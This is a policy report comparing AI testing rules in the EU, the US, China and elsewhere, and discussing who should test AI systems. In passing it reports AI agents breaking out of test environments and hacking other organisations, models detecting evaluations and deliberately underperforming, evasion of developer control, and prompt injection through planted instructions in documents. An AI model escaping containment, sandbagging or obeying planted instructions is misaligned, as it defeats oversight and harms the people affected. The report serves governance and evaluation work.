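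External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use, which would at least reveal some of the clues a model might detect. Evaluations must also be reproducible, so that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Under Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation, testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario they are examining. If those people could retrain the model or give it better tools, the testers should do the same. Testing must also match the expected use, so a provider that knows businesses will connect its model to payment systems should test it with comparable tools.

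The same appendix requires signatories to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. The Code defines deception to include detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness is therefore a compliance problem as well as a scientific one, although the Code can't specify how to solve it.

Under Appendix 3.3, signatories test their safeguards against attacks, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, which use extra training to remove a model's refusals. The more a provider's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test has to be. The provider must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective. Given Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks, it would be hard to argue that testing against a fixed list of old attacks is still state of the art.

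However, the Code has no pass mark. Each signatory defines its own risk levels, adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. The lack of a pass mark is understandable, because nobody has established what failure rate would be tolerable for, say, a safeguard against biological weapons. But it means that two companies could get identical results and only one might have to hold back its model.

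The provider reports its methods and results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Five samples will usually miss a rare failure, but they show the AI Office what kind of test the provider ran. The provider must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

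### Retesting and monitoring

OWASP and Darapaneni and colleagues left open how much retesting a change requires. The Code is more specific about when signatories have to act.

| Event | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| A trigger point that it has set in advance, such as an amount of training or a wider group of users | Runs lighter evaluations, which may be automated and need not meet the standards of Appendix 3 |
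| First release on the EU market | Completes a full risk assessment |
| A deliberate change that undermines the earlier case for release, such as access to powerful new tools | Completes a new full assessment before releasing the change |
| An incident, a near miss or a better test method that undermines the earlier case | Reassesses the model and updates its report within a reasonable time |
| Six months since the last report, for its most capable models | Reassesses the model and updates its report, with some exceptions |

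A provider doing a full assessment need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, but it has to judge which old results still apply to a changed model.

Monitoring continues after release. Measure 3.5 suggests methods such as collecting complaints, paying people who report faults, watching public forums, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider that uses the model in its own products must also monitor it there. The provider also gives some independent evaluators free access to the model.

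The Code lets a provider skip outside evaluation, free access for evaluators and the six-monthly update for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different risk scenario. It must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. It must also have no known difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

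This exemption makes sense for a smaller version of a model that has already been thoroughly tested. It is harder to justify when two models are equally capable but behave differently, because the provider has to consider only the differences it knows about or has reason to suspect. A friendlier version of a model could score the same on every benchmark and still be easier to persuade to do something harmful. The reference model itself may not have been fully assessed under the Code, because a model released before the Code's publication can qualify if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

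### The gap between model and system

The duty in Article 55 concerns models. The Code's chapter states that it is relevant only to providers of these models and does not cover AI systems. Under the chapter, providers should consider the software into which others will foreseeably build the model, but only to assess systemic risks. The Code requires every signatory to examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

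A model could therefore pass every evaluation under the Code and still issue undeserved refunds in the retailer's shop, because its developer was never required to test for that. The developer doesn't know the shop's refund policy and has no reason to check whether the order tool returns other people's records.

The Act requires testing of AI systems whose uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, assessing creditworthiness, and certain safety functions in regulated products. Issuing refunds is not one of these uses. The General Data Protection Regulation still applies to the refund agent and requires companies, where appropriate, to test regularly whether their security measures protect personal data. This could include testing whether the agent leaks a customer's address, but not whether it grants undeserved refunds.

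Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to assess whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments. This agent would probably be high-risk. If the retailer builds it, the retailer will have to meet the requirements in the European Commission's text of *Article 9* as its provider. Providers must test a high-risk system before release to choose suitable risk controls and check that the system performs consistently, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

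The Act lets the provider choose any threshold that suits the system's purpose. A strict threshold requires a large test. For example, to promise that at most one unsuitable customer in 1,000 will get credit, the retailer would need to run about 3,000 independent test cases without a failure.

Article 9 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it doesn't mention adversarial testing. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* comes closest to requiring it. High-risk systems must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. They must also be as resilient as possible to ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs. The credit agent might fail because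 an applicant has planted instructions in a payslip, or because the payslip has an unfamiliar layout.

Article 15 specifies the property a system must have but doesn't prescribe an attack to test it. A proof may be enough for a spending limit, but it's hard to see how a provider could show that a language model resists planted instructions without testing it on some.

Under the 2026 amendment, high-risk systems that also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions in that law. They must still meet the separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

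The provider of a high-risk system may also need help from the model's supplier. The amended Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This should make it easier for the retailer to learn that its supplier has changed the model, but the retailer still has to test the credit agent itself.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

The testing duties for high-risk AI begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The high-risk rules were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, but Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation.

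The rules will generally apply to systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A credit agent launched in November 2027 and left largely unchanged might never have to comply with Articles 9 and 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

For agents built on language models, a lot will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. The retailer could replace the model and leave its instructions, tools and screens unchanged. A static comparison would show one changed setting, but the new model might treat applicants quite differently. Under a sensible reading of the law, such a replacement would probably be significant, at least if it affects who gets credit.

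The same law made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a model company's own chatbot. The Office can order access to these systems, inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. It can't use these powers to enforce Articles 9 and 15, because those articles don't apply yet.

### Enforcement since August 2026

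The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself either to assess compliance, when the information it has requested from the provider isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

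An investigation of compliance therefore normally begins with documents, and the European Commission runs the model if they don't settle the matter. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access ranging from ordinary use through a programming interface to the model's weights, and can request the same access that the provider's own staff have. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

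The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record its tests. A provider that could read the prompts might learn what the Commission was looking for and prepare the model for those questions. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. An agent limited to ten messages an hour, for example, would be almost impossible to red-team properly.

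The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the model rules, including by refusing to give access. The provider first gets at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can act sooner and temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

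So far, the public record consists mainly of requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

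OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

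The AI Office may have too few staff to use its powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. A team of 36 can review reports from 5 to 15 providers, but without outside experts it could probably carry out only a few in-depth evaluations a year.

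### The older rule for banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which regulates the computer security of financial firms, has applied since January 2025. Article 26 requires some firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates the methods of attackers who pose a real threat to the firm. Regulators choose the firms based on factors such as their importance to the financial system and their technological risks.

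The test must take place at least every three years, although the regulator can ask a firm to test more or less often. The testers attack the live systems that support several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. The regulator approves the scope beforehand. Afterwards, the firm submits a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the authority confirms that the test met the rules.

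Detailed rules from 2025 require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about it in advance, so the test also shows whether the staff who defend the systems notice the attack and respond well. The mystery shopper proposed for the refund agent works similarly, but on a far smaller scale.

DORA also restricts who may carry out the attacks. Testers need proven expertise, a good reputation, and insurance against damage caused by their mistakes. They must also hold a recognised certification or follow a formal code of conduct. A firm may use its own staff if the regulator approves and the firm avoids conflicts of interest, but it must still get its intelligence about likely attackers from outside and hire outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers every time.

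Parts of this would work well for AI agents. A live test includes the forgotten scripts and tired employees that a test copy may leave out, and a regulator who approves the scope can stop a firm from choosing only easy targets. But the three-year interval would be too long, because a company may replace the model inside an agent several times in that time.

DORA also has a narrower aim than the AI Act. It is meant to keep financial firms running safely through cyberattacks and technical failures, so its testers have no general duty to check whether a credit agent treats applicants fairly or advises them accurately. But if a large bank lets an agent approve payments as part of a critical function, the red team may attack that agent on the live system. No EU law requires an equivalent attack on the retailer's refund agent.

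## What dynamic testing do the United States and other countries require?

Unlike the EU, the United States has no general requirement to test the most advanced AI models by attacking them. Three states require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and one of them will also require an annual audit, but none of these laws expressly requires anyone to run a model. China comes closer to the EU's requirement because it expects companies to test a system with a large set of questions before offering it to the public. Japan, Singapore and the UK mostly publish advice.

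Around 2024, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected more countries to make red teaming mandatory. It thought governments can't easily set numerical standards for generative AI, but can list the harms that worry them most and require independent testers to look for them. The main US step toward mandatory red teaming was the 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. We can compare the rules that have appeared since by whether they call for testing a running system, which systems they cover, when the testing must happen, how thorough it must be, and whether the rules are binding.

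### Three state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. The three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

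All three laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They count only harm that comes about in certain ways, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The retailer and its refund agent are far outside the scope of these laws.

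SB 53's main section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and uses third parties to assess risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet the last requirement by saying so.

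SB 53 arguably implies a duty to test. The framework must describe how the developer reduces risks "based on the results of assessments", and it's hard to assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon without prompting it. But a developer could also base an assessment on documents. It might reason, for example, that its new model closely resembles an older one and used less computing power. That would be a weak assessment, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard to exclude it.

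The duty to comply with the framework has more force. If a developer promises in its framework that experts will spend 200 hours attacking each new model, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping this testing. If it promises only to "consider external testing where appropriate", there is almost nothing to enforce. Developers therefore take on more legal risk by making specific promises, although publication puts some pressure on them to be specific, because anyone can see that a framework is vague.

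SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer would be unwise to claim that its model cannot help with biological weapons if nobody has tried to make it help. Because the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, it discourages careless claims more than it compels testing.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". The version the legislature passed in 2025 went further and required developers to keep records that would let others repeat their tests, but lawmakers replaced it before it took effect. The new text lets a state office consider extra reporting and publication requirements, but does not clearly give it the power to order a test.

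Two definitions in the New York and Illinois laws help testers. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger the public report. And if a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to bring out deception, the developer need not report a critical safety incident, which removes a reason to avoid such tests.

The rules on internal use are looser. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that makes no such assessment has nothing to summarise, though its framework must still describe how it approaches that risk.

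*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The statute clearly covers the companies' role, but government verification is less developed because the main section gives no official the power to run a model, as the European Commission can. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment.

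### Could an auditor complete the Illinois audit without running a model?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 1 January 2028, to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section covers the safety framework, the public reports on new models, the summaries on internal use, and the ban on misleading statements.

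The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to implement them. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, but none of these items requires testing a model.

If a developer's framework commits it to 200 hours of attacks on each new model, the auditor can check the testers' contract, timesheets and findings, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. If these records match the commitment, the developer has complied. This confirms that the test took place, but not that the testers were skilled or that a second team would have reached the same result. A developer whose framework doesn't commit it to any attacks could also pass the audit.

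Some provisions could lead an auditor to do more. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might include the model itself. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors sometimes repeat a control themselves instead of relying on its record, and an AI auditor could rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations. But frontier AI doesn't yet have generally accepted auditing standards, so a developer could dispute whether this provision requires the auditor to rerun anything.

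The ban on misleading statements is the best argument for testing the model. If a developer has told the public that its model reliably refuses to help with weapons, the most direct way to check is to ask the model for that help. But an auditor could still reasonably review only the documents, because of the exemption for good faith. Under that exemption, the legal question is what the developer knew and whether its statement was reasonable, and old test records may be better evidence of that than a new test.

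The annual schedule is another limitation. If a developer released a model in February and replaced it in August, an auditor who arrived in November would be checking the paperwork for a model that few people still used.

Lawyers and policy trackers describe the audit differently. The title of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to audits "of AI models", but the firm's analysis correctly limits the audit to compliance with the framework section. It also notes that the Act does not define "internal controls". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The words "this Section" favour the narrower reading. Under that reading, the auditor would not have to check whether the developer reported incidents within 72 hours or protected whistleblowers, because those duties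 are in other sections.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* classifies the audit as a "testing requirement". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* refers only to a "third-party audit requirement", which leaves the scope open. A customer who hears that a model passed a safety audit will probably assume that someone tried to make it fail.

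The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The methods section should show whether the auditor ran any tests, but the developer chooses the redactions, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, even though the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. If a federal law requires equivalent audits, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead. DLA Piper mentions a draft bill in Congress that would have the federal government license the auditors.

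### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on what his administration calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and external review, according to *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

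Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave one of the fuller explanations. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that he described layers of oversight, from internal risk reviews to "outside auditors and evaluators". Each company's board would then independently review the auditors' reports. Including evaluators is encouraging because they would normally run the model.

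The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after officials met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By then, they will also announce how they plan to introduce internal controls, including some to ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

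The auditor's job is unclear. The words "to monitor model safety" could describe the work of the internal team, the auditor or both. Stan (2026) assigns monitoring to the auditors in the headline, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but only to the internal team in a table. Monitoring might mean reading a monthly report, watching live logs, or attacking each new model before release. The published commitments also don't specify which models the auditor covers, who sees the findings, or what happens if the findings are bad. Stan notes that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing.

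The deadlines also come in an awkward order. A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. The board committee could hold its first review before the auditor has examined anything. A company could meet every deadline even if no one outside it had run a model.

The accord may still lead to real tests. A company could, for example, hire people to attack the controls meant to keep its agents out of other systems, which would be the most direct way to find out whether those controls work. But the accord is voluntary, and such testing would depend on the contract each company signs.

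### Tests by the federal government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, comes closer to dynamic testing, though only for cyberattacks. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a threshold from that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

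Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models. Thirty days is enough for a serious test, but outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests are because the benchmarking process is classified. In September, advocates of AI regulation asked President Trump to publish at least the voluntary framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

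The government has some reason to keep its test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model on them, and publishing them might help attackers. But the government could still publish how many models it tests, how long it spends on them, and what happens after a bad result.

### NIST guidance and federal agencies

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It recommends testing systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. A 2024 companion document applies the framework to generative AI. According to IAPP, it discusses red teaming at length and encourages it as a way to find "unforeseen failure modes". The document suggests testing against attacks such as planted instructions and poisoned training data.

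This advice would suit the refund agent, but the retailer doesn't have to follow it, and the documents set no minimum number of attacks. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Those changes would affect which harms an organisation looks for more than how it tests for them.

Federal agencies have a firmer duty when they use AI themselves. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An AI agent that decided claims for disability benefits would normally qualify. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use.

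The memorandum also requires an agency that can't see the vendor's code, model or data to use another method, such as sending the system queries and observing its answers. This is an explicit duty to run the system, which the state laws on frontier developers lack. However, the agency doesn't have to attack the system, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirement in some cases.

The duty applies directly to the agency, and to the vendor only through the contract. A second memorandum from April 2025, on purchasing, directs agencies to secure the contract terms they need to monitor and evaluate what they buy. A December 2025 memorandum requires agencies that buy language models to ask for documents, such as usage policies and summaries of the model's properties, which the agencies can check without running the model.

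### Rewards for finding faults in Colorado and Texas

Colorado and Texas have instead tried giving companies a legal defence if they find their own faults. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. To use the defence, a company had to discover the violation through red teaming, user feedback or an internal review, fix it, and follow NIST's framework or a comparable one. IAPP describes the Act as letting companies comply by showing that they had done red teaming, but red teaming alone was not enough.

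Under those terms, if testers found that the retailer's credit agent turned down qualified older applicants, the retailer would have had a defence against the state's attorney general, but only if it corrected the problem. Colorado's legislature postponed the Act in 2025, to the end of June 2026, and continued to debate replacing it, so a company should check the current law before relying on this defence.

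The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Unlike Colorado's defence, this provision does not mention repairs, but a separate one gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

The Texas defence is generous, but companies will rarely need it. Most of the law's bans apply only to people who build or use AI intending to cause harm, such as unlawful discrimination. If testers find that the credit agent accidentally disadvantages one group, the retailer has probably not broken the Texas law, so the defence gives it little extra reason to test.

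Such rewards have an advantage over the Illinois audit because a company benefits from finding an actual fault rather than from having its records in order. But neither state specifies how thoroughly a company must test, so one that makes 20 attempts and happens to find a violation is better protected than one that makes 20,000 and misses it.

### China's question banks

In practice, China's rules require providers to test many generative AI services before offering them to the public. According to IAPP, the rules do not explicitly mention red teaming, but thorough testing would probably involve some. The details are in the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, which a national standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use these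 requirements when deciding whether a service can register.

Under the 2024 requirements, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of business ethics. It then asks the system at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

There are two further sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the system should refuse and one that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 questions, it must refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first set and no more than 5 percent of those from the second. Like the honest customers in the refund agent's test plan, the second set prevents a provider from passing by making its system refuse almost everything.

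These are the most specific numbers in any of the rules compared here, and the sample is large enough to distinguish services slightly above the pass mark from those slightly below it. A service that gives unacceptable answers 12 percent of the time has only about a 3 percent chance of passing the 1,000-question test, while one that does so 8 percent of the time has about a 99 percent chance. The pass mark is still low, since the second service would give about 80,000 unacceptable answers to a million similar questions.

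The bigger weakness is that the questions don't change in response to the system's answers. Providers are supposed to update the question bank, ideally every month, but each test uses a fixed set, as a benchmark does. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against people who adapt. The requirements also mix safety with political control, so a pass partly shows that a system avoids subjects the government dislikes.

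### Guidance from Japan, Singapore and the UK

Japan's AI Safety Institute published a voluntary guide to red teaming in September 2024 and updated it in 2025. It sets out 15 steps, from setting up a team and choosing attack scenarios to reporting the results and following up on repairs. It recommends testing before release and again at suitable intervals afterwards. It covers whole systems that contain language models, so it would apply to the refund agent's tools and data as well as its model.

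Singapore's voluntary guidance is closest to what the retailer needs. In 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The draft covered four risks: false answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. For the refund agent, these could mean inventing a refund policy, insulting a customer, revealing an address, or being tricked into making a payment. A separate framework for agents, published in January 2026, recommends testing whether an agent follows policies and uses its tools correctly, as well as checking its final answer.

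The UK has relied on voluntary agreements and advice. AISI tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. For other companies, the government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It calls for security testing before release and recommends independent testers with relevant technical skills, a preference IAPP had noted in the government's earlier proposals. The code concerns security, so a company could follow it closely and still miss other failures, such as an agent that grants undeserved refunds when customers are polite.

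Canada also has a voluntary code that recommends adversarial testing. The government intended it to apply until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

Voluntary guides can be more detailed than laws, and their publishers can revise them quickly when new kinds of attack appear. The guides may also gain legal weight later. Colorado and Texas both tied parts of the legal defences in their laws to NIST's guidance, and a court in a negligence case might ask why a company had ignored a well-known government guide.

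### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards that companies can adopt or require of their suppliers. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can hire a certification body to check whether it meets the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The certifier checks that the company has such a process and follows it but does not have to attack the product, so certification is not a test result. Like the Illinois audit, this check can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised, but not that a test was too weak.

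ISO and IEC address testing itself in another series, ISO/IEC 42119. In 2025 they published an overview of how to test AI systems and were preparing a part on red teaming. A shared method would help a retailer compare suppliers and could give the auditors in Illinois a standard to audit against. It would not make testing compulsory unless a law, a regulator or a contract referred to it.

### The rules compared

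Of these rules, China's and the one that binds US federal agencies most clearly require running a system to test it, but neither expressly requires adversarial testing. Neither applies to an ordinary US retailer's refund agent.

| Rule | Must anyone run the system? | Which system? | When? | How thoroughly? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not expressly | Frontier models | Reports due at release | As the developer's framework promises | Yes |
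| New York's RAISE Act | Not expressly | Frontier models | Reports due at release, from January 2027 | As the developer's framework promises | Yes |
| Illinois's annual audit | No | None; the audit covers the developer's compliance | Every year from 2028 | No standard for tests | Yes |
| White House accord | Not stated | Not stated | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Not stated | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Yes, if the developer takes part | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Classified | No |
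| NIST's framework and generative AI profile | Recommended | Any AI system | Before deployment and regularly afterwards | The organisation decides | No |
| Rules for US federal agencies | Yes | High-impact AI that agencies use | Before deployment | Must reflect expected real use | Yes, on agencies, with waivers |
| Colorado's 2024 defence | No, but finding and fixing a fault helps | AI for important decisions about people | No set time | Not specified | An incentive; later postponed |
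| Texas's defence | No, but finding a fault helps | Any AI system the law covers | No set time | Not specified | An incentive |
| China's requirements | Yes | Many public generative AI services | Before launch | At least 1,000 questions, with 90 percent acceptable answers | In practice |
| Japan's guide | Recommended | Systems that contain language models | Before release and at intervals | A 15-step process | No |
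| Singapore's guidance | Recommended | Applications and agents | Mainly before deployment | Depends on the risks | No |
| UK code of practice | Recommended | AI models and systems | Before release | Security tests, preferably by independent testers | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Depends on the organisation's own process | AI systems the organisation manages | As that process sets out | The organisation decides | Only if a contract or law requires it |

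## Who should carry out the testing?

Most testing rules don't specify who should do it. A developer's own staff know the system best and can start earliest, so they will probably always do most of the testing. They also have the most to lose from a bad result, which is why regulators and customers want someone else to repeat the tests that they, as outsiders, rely on. It is less clear how independent outside testers can be when they work with the company's consent, and whether anyone will act on their findings.

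### The model's developer and the company that deploys it

Two companies share responsibility for the refund agent: the one that trained the model and the retailer that built the agent around it.

The model's developer can test versions that lack safeguards, and can retrain the model after a bad result. The retailer knows its own refund policy and servers, but usually can't change the model. If its testers find that the agent obeys instructions planted in attachments, the retailer can respond the same day by stopping the agent from opening them. Only the developer can train the model to resist such instructions, which would also protect the developer's other customers.

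Each company should therefore test what it can see and fix, and tell the other what it finds. The retailer has no reason to spend its ten days of testing checking whether the model can help with nerve agents.

### Seven kinds of tester

| Tester | What they see that others miss | Who usually pays | What could bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Unfinished versions, private instructions, past faults | Their employer | Launch dates, loyalty, and habits they share with the builders |
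| Paid contractors | Attacks that worked on other clients' systems | The company under test | Hope of another contract |
| Independent evaluators | Weak arguments that insiders have come to accept | Donors, or sometimes the developer | Dependence on the company for access |
| Government institutes | Secret information about weapons and attackers | Taxpayers | National priorities, and a wish to keep developers cooperating |
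| Bug-bounty participants | Unusual ideas from a large and varied crowd | The company, for each fault it accepts | Attention only to faults that earn a reward |
| Subject experts | Errors that sound plausible to everyone else | The company or the evaluator | Assumptions from work that didn't involve AI |
| People affected by the system | Harm in ordinary use | Often nobody | Experience that may not be typical |

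Some of these biases come from how testers are paid, and a company can use one to counter another. A contractor on a fixed fee who hopes for more work has a reason to report that the system is fine. A bounty hunter earns nothing unless she finds a fault, so she has a reason to exaggerate small ones, and she may leave no record of failed attacks.

Some evaluators refuse developers' money. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute that audits frontier developers, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and accepts no cash from such companies or their executives. This removes one source of pressure, but the evaluator still needs the company to grant it access for future audits.

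Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It also objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and leaves out concerns such as privacy. The second objection seems stronger, because a voluntary agreement gives an institute a reason to be tactful, but an institute that doesn't test for privacy faults won't find any.

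Developers see outside testing mainly as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expects it to help confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes it as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Both descriptions start from the developer's claims, but outsiders can also look for harms that those claims don't cover. The people who suffer those harms may be the first to notice them.

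Using several testers guards against honest mistakes as well as bias. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 percent. However, a company that commissioned all five and published only the most favourable report would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one report that missed the fault. The mistakes also won't be independent if all five run the same published attacks. Five similar firms may therefore be less useful than one firm, one subject expert and a few customers.

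### Testing as "the last pass"

Interviews with testers show how an organisation can weaken a test without anyone falsifying a result. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eight were internal testers, including three engineers who did red teaming on top of their main job. Five were university researchers, two worked for outsourcing firms, one was a product manager and one was an outside risk expert. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience.

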